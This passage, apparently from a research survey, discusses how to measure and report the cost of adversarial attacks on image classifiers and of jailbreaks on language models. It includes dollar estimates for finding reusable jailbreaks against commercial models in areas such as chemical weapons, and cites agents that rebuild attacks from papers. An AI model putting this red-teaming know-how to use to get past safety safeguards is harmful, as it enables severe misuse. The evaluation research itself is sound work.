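Separate counts can serve both, because a reader can weight each kind of call as needed, which a single total in FLOPs doesn't allow. For example, ReNeLLM reaches 60% with one victim call and 17.5 attacker calls, while PAIR needs up to 13 victim calls and an average of 7.1 attacker calls. ReNeLLM saves up to 12 victim calls and uses about 10 more attacker calls, so its total is lower if a victim call counts for more than about 0.9 attacker calls. The true threshold is somewhat higher, since 13 is PAIR's limit and requests that succeed early use fewer victim calls.

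But a count of calls doesn't account for differences in their length. A call that produces 1,000 tokens takes far more compute than one that produces 50, and FLOPs do capture this difference. The protocol from He and colleagues leaves out token usage and prices, as they acknowledge.

### Who pays for preparation?

Neither method counts everything an attacker does before the first request. The FLOPs formulas start at the first step and have no term for training an attacker model. Fair-ASR counts the victim calls that AutoDAN-Turbo makes in its warm-up rounds, when it builds a reusable library of strategies. As with training an image generator, these calls add less to each request when more requests follow. Fair-ASR doesn't count the human work of writing templates, which may be why templates do so well. The best set of eight templates averaged 90.7% over five victims, more than all but one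 of the attacker-model searches.

Both comparisons also leave out attackers trained in advance to generate attacks, such as AdvPrompter and AmpleGCG, which are the closest counterparts of the generators used in image attacks. Ehghaghi and colleagues use the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as their attacker. He and colleagues use the same model and repeat their tests with a Mistral model of similar size.

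The FLOPs method could include training without much difficulty. If a backward pass takes twice the compute of a forward pass, training takes about 6*N* FLOPs per token. As an invented example, suppose someone trains an attacker model with 7 billion parameters on 10 million tokens, and each request then takes 40 TFLOPs less than with PAIR. The training would take 420,000 TFLOPs, which the savings would offset only after 10,500 requests. Spread over the 200 requests of HarmBench, it would add 2,100 TFLOPs to each, about four times what GCG needs to reach 50% on Tulu3-DPO. If the training were left out, this attacker would appear to use the least compute of all.

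Attackers can also reuse preparation done by others, such as published code. Fang and colleagues used AI agents to turn papers into working attacks, which took an average of 28 minutes per attack. For five of the attacks, versions built from the paper alone had an average success rate of 66.5%, compared with 86.3% for versions built from the paper and its official code.

### The price of a reusable attack

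Timm and colleagues estimate, in dollars, the fixed cost of finding an attack that can be reused without a new search for each request. They count an attack as reusable if it succeeds on at least 75% of the test requests in one of five areas of severe misuse, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. In July 2026, they tried 1,000 random combinations of known techniques on flagship commercial models. Finding a reusable attack cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimate that finding one would cost more than $14,200, if one exists.

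The two lower figures are averages, the total spending divided by the number of attacks found: 63 for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Timm and colleagues also estimate what someone would spend who wants one reusable attack in a particular area and stops at the first. This attacker tries each candidate on 8 requests and continues to a full test of 103 only if at least half succeed. If a share *s* of candidates pass the first test, the expected number of attempts per candidate is

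$$8 + s\,(103 - 8)$$

With *s* at 5%, this is about 13 attempts instead of 103. The estimate multiplies the number of attempts by the price per attempt and the expected number of candidates, then adjusts for near-copies among the candidates. In the areas where Timm and colleagues found reusable attacks, the estimate is $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without the first test, the highest estimate for Gemini 3.1 Pro rises to about $6,200.

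The $14,200 figure is harder to interpret. By the published formula, the lower bound should depend on each model's price and fall by more than 90% when the attacker uses the first test and almost no candidate passes it. But the same figure appears for every model and area without a reusable attack, with or without the first test. It is safer to read it as a sign that the search found nothing than as the cost of an attack.

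The judge affects these counts too. Timm and colleagues accept an answer only if it passes three automated checks. Against human labels on 600 answers, the checks wrongly accepted 2.3% of failures and missed 23.6% of successes. If a reader knows the false-positive rate *a* and the false-negative rate *b*, they can estimate the true success rate *p* from the reported rate *r*:

$$p = \frac{r - a}{1 - a - b}$$

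With these error rates, an attack would need a true success rate of about 98% to score the 75% required to count as reusable. In biology, the checks missed a third of the successes and counted no failures as successes, so even a perfect attack would score only about 67% on average. This may be part of the reason Timm and colleagues found no reusable biology attack on any of the four models above. Ten biology attacks did qualify on an earlier model, Grok 4.3, so perhaps the checks miss fewer successes when an attack is strong.

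The dollar estimates cover only the calls to the victim, and assume that the attacker already has Timm and colleagues' toolkit of 67 techniques. They leave out the expertise needed to choose which techniques to combine. When an experienced tester chose the combinations, 385 of 500 were reusable on Grok 4.5, compared with 63 of 1,000 random ones. The tests also exclude gradient search and attacks that adapt to the victim's answers. Timm and colleagues left both for later because they cost much more to run, although they may work better against the most robust models.

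## What should a paper report, and what can a reader recover when it does not?

A paper doesn't have to state an attack's total cost if it gives the figures a reader needs to calculate it. Even papers that discuss cost directly often omit one of those figures.

### Three cost statements

MTA, one of the attacks in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, trains a new source model before it attacks anything. Qin, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Training Meta-Surrogate Model for Transferable Adversarial Attack*, train this model so that adversarial examples built on it also fool a set of existing classifiers. On CIFAR-10, with eight existing classifiers, each training iteration takes about 2.5 trillion FLOPs. They train for 60 epochs in batches of 64, and the dataset has 50,000 training images, so the total is

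$$\frac{60 \times 50{,}000}{64} \times 2.5 \times 10^{12} \approx 1.17 \times 10^{17} \text{ FLOPs}$$

or 117 quadrillion. On ImageNet, training has three stages, and they give the cost only for the last. With Inception-v3 as the existing classifier, that stage takes 50,000 iterations at 3.2 trillion FLOPs, or 160 quadrillion. The other two stages account for 150,000 of the 200,000 iterations. A reader can't simply scale up the known figure, because the earlier stages train only part of the network, on smaller images but in larger batches.

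The paper does not report how much compute it takes to attack an image from either dataset. A reader could work this out by rebuilding the new model from the published diagram and counting the FLOPs in ten attack steps. The researchers also had to train the eight CIFAR-10 classifiers themselves, for 200 epochs each, and the paper does not report how much compute that took.

*Adversarial Attack across Datasets* (Qin, Xiong and colleagues, 2021), by most of the same team, reports both training and per-image compute for another attack, ICE, which is meant for an attacker who doesn't know the victim's dataset, labels or image size. Training takes 1.3 trillion FLOPs per iteration for 50,000 iterations, or 65 quadrillion in total. Each attack step takes 1.2 billion FLOPs, so ten steps take 12 billion per image. Ordinary iterated attacks run on three classifiers, so they take 10.2 billion per step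 and 102 billion per image. ICE therefore saves 90 billion FLOPs per image, and its savings equal its training compute after about 720,000 images.

This calculation assumes that the 10.2 billion covers one step, though the wording is slightly ambiguous. If it covered all ten steps, ICE would take more computation per image than the ordinary attacks, but Qin and colleagues conclude that it takes less.

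The same paper introduces SA, a universal perturbation made of three sine waves, one for each colour channel. Training SA takes 7.7 quadrillion FLOPs. Adding the waves to an image takes almost none, so Qin and colleagues call SA the most efficient method they tested. But SA has to be used on about 75,000 images before its total computation, including training, falls to that of an ordinary iterated attack. For 10,000 images, it takes about 7.5 times as much. The paper doesn't report the computation used to train the existing classifiers or the generators it uses as baselines.

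*A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) compares BAJ, an attack on language models, with other attacks by the average number of seconds each needs to produce a prompt on the same hardware. Its cost analysis explicitly excludes one-time preprocessing and training. A reader can therefore multiply an average by the number of prompts to get the time spent producing them, but can't calculate the total time or a break-even number. BAJ also merges models to build its source models, which the analysis describes as minimal overhead without giving a figure.

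A complete statement can be very short. *Reward Stealing Attack on Large Language Models* (2026) compares ReSA, which trains a helper model once, with Universal GCG, which searches once for an attack it can reuse. For *N* requests on one graphics card, the total times in seconds are

$$T_{GCG} = 15{,}582 + 2.45\,N, \qquad T_{ReSA} = 859 + 4.43\,N$$

ReSA and Universal GCG take the same total time at about 7,440 requests. The ReSA paper calls its method highly scalable because the training time per request shrinks towards zero, but Universal GCG takes less time beyond that number. Readers can check the claim because the paper gives both formulas.

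### A reporting form

The form below asks for the facts that made the comparisons in earlier sections possible or, when they were missing, impossible.

| Line | What to state | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Targeted or untargeted, and who or what chose the target classes | Some classes are much easier to reach than others |
| Inputs counted | How many, and which models had to classify them correctly first | Errors on unaltered images count as untargeted successes |
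| Perturbation budget | ε, its scale and how the attack measures the change | A larger budget makes any attack easier |
| Success matrix | One row per source, one column per victim, with sources marked | Readers can remove white-box results and weight the victims |
| Per-input cost | Forward and backward passes, seconds, batch size and hardware | Steps differ in the computation they need |
| Fixed cost | Training data, training time, number of networks and tuning runs | Success rates and running times don't reflect preparation |
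| Victim calls | All calls for each input, including those made while tuning | Each answer gives the attacker information or another attempt |
| Other budgets | Success at two or more further values of ε | Attacks lose success at different rates as ε falls |
| Total cost | The sum for 1, 1,000 and 100,000 inputs | The cheaper attack can change with the number of inputs |

A paper should report per-input cost separately for successes and failures if its attack stops as soon as it succeeds. The attack in *Mind the Spike* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, is limited to 300 steps in most runs, each with one forward and one backward pass. On a model with 4 billion parameters, a failed image takes about 20 seconds and a successful one takes a second or two. Such an attack therefore looks slower on a more resistant victim, even though the method hasn't changed.

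The study also reports totals of 3,900 images, 218,259 steps and about 23 hours on one Nvidia B200. That is an average of 56 steps and 21 seconds per image, but the median successful attack took only six steps. A reader given only the average would have a poor idea of how much compute either a successful or a failed attack takes.

A paper should report the exact number of calls an attack makes to the victim model, because verbal descriptions can mislead. *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) proposes stating the budget for each sample as a whole number, so that nobody can describe a five-round exchange with the victim as "one query". It also proposes reporting which part of the attack uses each of the victim's answers, which would reveal any undisclosed adaptation during the test.

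### The form filled in

Qin and colleagues tested MTA on eight CIFAR-10 victims and ran a per-input attack, M-PGD, and a generator, AEG, on the same victims. M-PGD is another name for the momentum attack, and AEG trains its generator together with a classifier trained to resist it. The entries describe these runs, not the papers that introduced the attacks. An empty cell means that the MTA paper doesn't give the figure. The averages and pass counts are calculated from that paper's results and settings.

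| Line | M-PGD, per-input | AEG, generator |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Untargeted | Untargeted |
| Inputs counted | Test images the victim classifies correctly | Test images the victim classifies correctly |
| Perturbation budget | 15 per pixel value, out of 255 | 15 per pixel value, out of 255 |
| Source models | Eight together, none of them a victim | |
| Success, 5 victims with new architectures | 79.0% | 90.3% |
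| Success, 3 victims with a source's architecture | 91.0% | 94.3% |
| Passes per input | 80 forward and 80 backward | 1 forward, through the generator |
| Seconds per input | | |
| Hardware | Nvidia Tesla P40 | Nvidia Tesla P40 |
| Networks trained for the attack | None beyond the sources | One generator and one classifier, 500 epochs |
| Training time | | |
| Tuning runs | | |
| Victim calls before the final attempt | None allowed | None allowed |
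| Success at ε = 8, 5 victims | 51.6% | 59.3% |
| Total cost for 1, 1,000 and 100,000 inputs | | |

AEG succeeds more often on every victim, but the table doesn't show how much computation it needs. The paper says that training AEG on ImageNet would take too much computation to attempt, but doesn't say how long training took on CIFAR-10. At 500 epochs of 50,000 images, training processes 25 million images. M-PGD could attack 312,500 images with 25 million pairs of forward and backward passes. This suggests that AEG would have to attack a very large number of images to save computation, though 312,500 isn't the break-even number, because the networks differ in size and each training image needs more than one pass.

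A reader can split the victims by architecture only because Qin and colleagues publish results for each one. Three victims are adversarially trained versions of architectures that also appear among the eight source models. AEG's lead is 3.3 points on these three and 11.3 on the other five. A single average over all eight victims would have hidden this difference.

The cell for AEG's source models is empty. The researchers compare attacks under the same set of source models but don't explain how AEG's training uses them. They also don't say whether they retrained AEG for ε = 8, so the two figures in that row may not reflect equal preparation.

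It is unclear how the researchers tuned either attack. For M-PGD, they chose the momentum setting that transferred best but don't name the models on which they measured transfer. If they used the eight victim models, the attack benefited from information that its stated assumptions rule out.

### Comparing two incomplete papers

A reader comparing two incomplete papers should first make the corrections that need only published numbers. The reader should exclude from both averages every model that either attack used as a source, as the SU and IDAA results showed. The reader can then keep only the victims that both papers tested, provided they are the same trained models and not just the same architecture. If the victim made no errors on clean images, as in TA-Bench, the reader can also convert accuracy under attack into a success rate.

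Relative improvements also need converting to percentage points. Qin and colleagues write that MTA improves on the IR-PGD attack by 54.8% on MobileNet-V3. The success rates are 91.8% for MTA and 59.3% for IR-PGD, a difference of 32.5 percentage points.

A reader can safely convert steps to passes if the paper states how many models and altered copies each step uses. In the MTA paper, with one source model, ten steps take 50 gradients per image for SI-N-PGD, which uses five copies per step, and ten for DI-PGD. The reader can't learn from this conversion how often DI-PGD would succeed with 50 gradients.

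Different sets of images leave a range instead of an exact rate. Suppose a paper reports success rate *r*, and a share *s* of its images also appears in the other paper's test. The success rate on the shared images must satisfy

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{r - (1-s)}{s}\right) \;\le\; r_{shared} \;\le\; \min\left(1,\ \frac{r}{s}\right)$$

The lower limit assumes that the attack succeeded on every image outside the shared set, and the upper limit that it failed on all of them. If two attacks have rates of 60% and 75% and each test shares 90% of its images with the other, the weaker attack reaches at most 66.7% on the shared images and the stronger at least 72.2%, so the stronger attack is still ahead. If they share only 70%, the weaker attack's upper limit is 85.7% and the stronger attack's lower limit is 64.3%, so either could be ahead.

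A mismatched comparison can still show which attack is better if the attack at a disadvantage wins. An attack that wins with a smaller budget would almost certainly win with an equal one. On ShuffleNet-V1, MTA succeeds on 79.6% of images at ε = 8, while DI-PGD succeeds on 72.5% at ε = 15. The same reasoning applies to goals. MTA's targeted rate on that victim is 70.3%, and those examples would score at least as high if any wrong label counted. TI-PGD's untargeted rate is 59.9%, so MTA is ahead even with the harder goal. If the attack with the smaller budget or harder goal had scored lower, we could not have concluded which was better.

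Other differences need a new experiment, because a reader cannot use arithmetic to estimate how an attack would do from another source model, at an untested budget or after more steps. MTA's results show how large the changes can be. In its own paper, with eight CIFAR-10 classifiers as sources, MTA averages 95.2% on CIFAR-10 victims, the highest of the attacks compared. In the first experiment of the ICE paper, Qin and colleagues use one CIFAR-10 classifier as the source and test MTA on CIFAR-100 victims, where it averages 49.2%, below the 61.0% of the one-step gradient-sign attack.

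Rerunning a baseline can also introduce new differences. When Qin and colleagues ran IR-PGD from ResNet-152 with ε = 15, it averaged 36.7% on three undefended victims. The results they copied from the original IR-PGD paper, with ε = 16, average 50.1% on the same architectures. Raising ε from 15 to 16 added 4.4 points to MTA's average on those victims, so the larger budget probably explains only about a third of the 13-point gap. Different images, settings or code may explain the rest. Anyone who reruns a baseline should therefore try to reproduce a published result before changing anything.

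Some missing information can't be recovered. If an attack's developers didn't record how many tuning runs failed, nobody can find out later, and nobody can repeat a test on a commercial model that its company has withdrawn. Total costs can also be unrecoverable. *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* prices the tokens used to generate each attack, but not the calls to its other components. The paper explains that a full comparison would need one rule for counting retries across all the attacks, and that the material available for the baselines doesn't support this.

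### What existing guidance asks for

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, by Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, already covers much of what a paper should report. They ask people who test defences to state whether each attack is targeted, to report every setting and how they chose it, and to plot success against the perturbation budget. They also recommend comparing results input by input. They acknowledge in a footnote that papers differ on whether the original input must be classified correctly, but their checklist has no item for which rule a paper used.

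The checklist doesn't include computing time either. Carlini and colleagues argue that hardly any realistic attacker could compute 100 steps but not 1,000, so they want testers to run the attack until it stops improving. They suggest checking this by doubling the number of steps, since a higher success rate would show that the attack hadn't converged.

That reasoning suits their purpose, because a defence that resists only quick attacks isn't secure. Someone testing a defence should use the strongest attack available and worry little about how much computation it takes. But when a paper claims that a new attack is better than an old one, readers need to know whether the new attack simply used more computation. The argument about steps also doesn't cover preparation, since an attacker who can easily run ten times as many steps may still be unable to train a generator for each of 1,000 classes.

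Conference checklists cover computation in more detail. ACL's *Reproducibility Checklist*, for a 2021 conference on language processing, lists the computing infrastructure, the average runtime or energy use of each model or algorithm, and the exact number of training and evaluation runs. The number of runs would fill the line for tuning. An older checklist from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS includes a question on whether the paper gives the total compute and the type of hardware.

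But a project's total compute can include more than the attack. In *Mind the Spike*, all the experiments together would cost about $360 at rental prices, including about $150 for the attack. A reader couldn't predict the cost of attacking another thousand images from either figure alone. To do that, they would need the one-time cost and the cost per input reported separately, which neither checklist question requires.

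Enforcement is also light. NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers of evaluations and datasets that answering "no" to some checklist questions is typically not a reason to reject a paper. This encourages honesty, but a paper that omits a cost may face no consequences. Reviewers could instead require the split between training cost and per-input cost only when a paper claims that its attack is faster, cheaper or more efficient.

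### Does full reporting cost too much?

Most lines of the form take almost no effort to fill in, because the experimenter already knows the goal, the budget and the number of networks. A wrapper like the one in AttackBench can count passes automatically. Recording tuning runs takes some discipline, but no extra computation.

The matrix and the extra budgets are a more serious burden, especially for generators that need new training for each source. An experimenter can reduce it by testing fewer images. If *n* images are a random sample and the true success rate is *p*, the standard error of the measured rate is

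$$\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n}}$$

At a success rate of 50%, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points with 5,000 images and 2.2 with 500. For a per-input attack, testing 500 images per source-victim pair instead of 5,000 cuts the work by 90% and still shows any large difference between victims. Using fewer test images doesn't reduce the training a generator needs, so a developer who can train a generator on only one source model should mark the table rows for the other sources as untested.

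Some attacks can cover extra budgets without extra runs. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attack that looks for the smallest successful change gives the whole curve of success against budget at once. The experimenter sorts the results by the size of the change and counts how many fall under each budget. Fixed-budget attacks still need extra runs.

Publishing the result for every image and victim model would help readers most for the least effort. For 1,000 images and 13 victims, this is a file of 13,000 yes-or-no entries. With it, a reader can remove a victim, restrict the comparison to shared images or check how many images fooled every model, without running an attack.

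Omissions in a paper also leave more work for other researchers. According to Carlini and colleagues, researchers who examined defences from a 2018 conference spent five times as long rebuilding them as testing them. Releasing code and trained models, as was done with the TTP generators, prevents much of this extra work.

### Does a ranking need one number?

A leaderboard needs some rule for putting attacks in order, and few people will read a full matrix for each of a hundred attacks. But any single number that includes cost has to assume a number of inputs. The total times for the two language-model attacks above show how much depends on that choice:

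| Requests | Universal GCG | ReSA |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.0 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 10,000 | 11.1 hours | 12.5 hours |
| 100,000 | 72.4 hours | 123.3 hours |

ReSA takes less than a third of the time for 1,000 requests but 70% more time for 100,000. A ranking by total time is still useful if it includes the number of requests, and a leaderboard could let readers enter their own number.

Sometimes one attack is better on every measure, so the ranking doesn't depend on how the measures are weighted. In the ICE paper, for example, SA takes about an eighth of ICE's training computation and almost no computation per image, and it succeeds more often on all four victims in the first experiment. When one attack takes less computation and the other succeeds more often, anyone ranking them has to state how much extra computation a higher success rate is worth.
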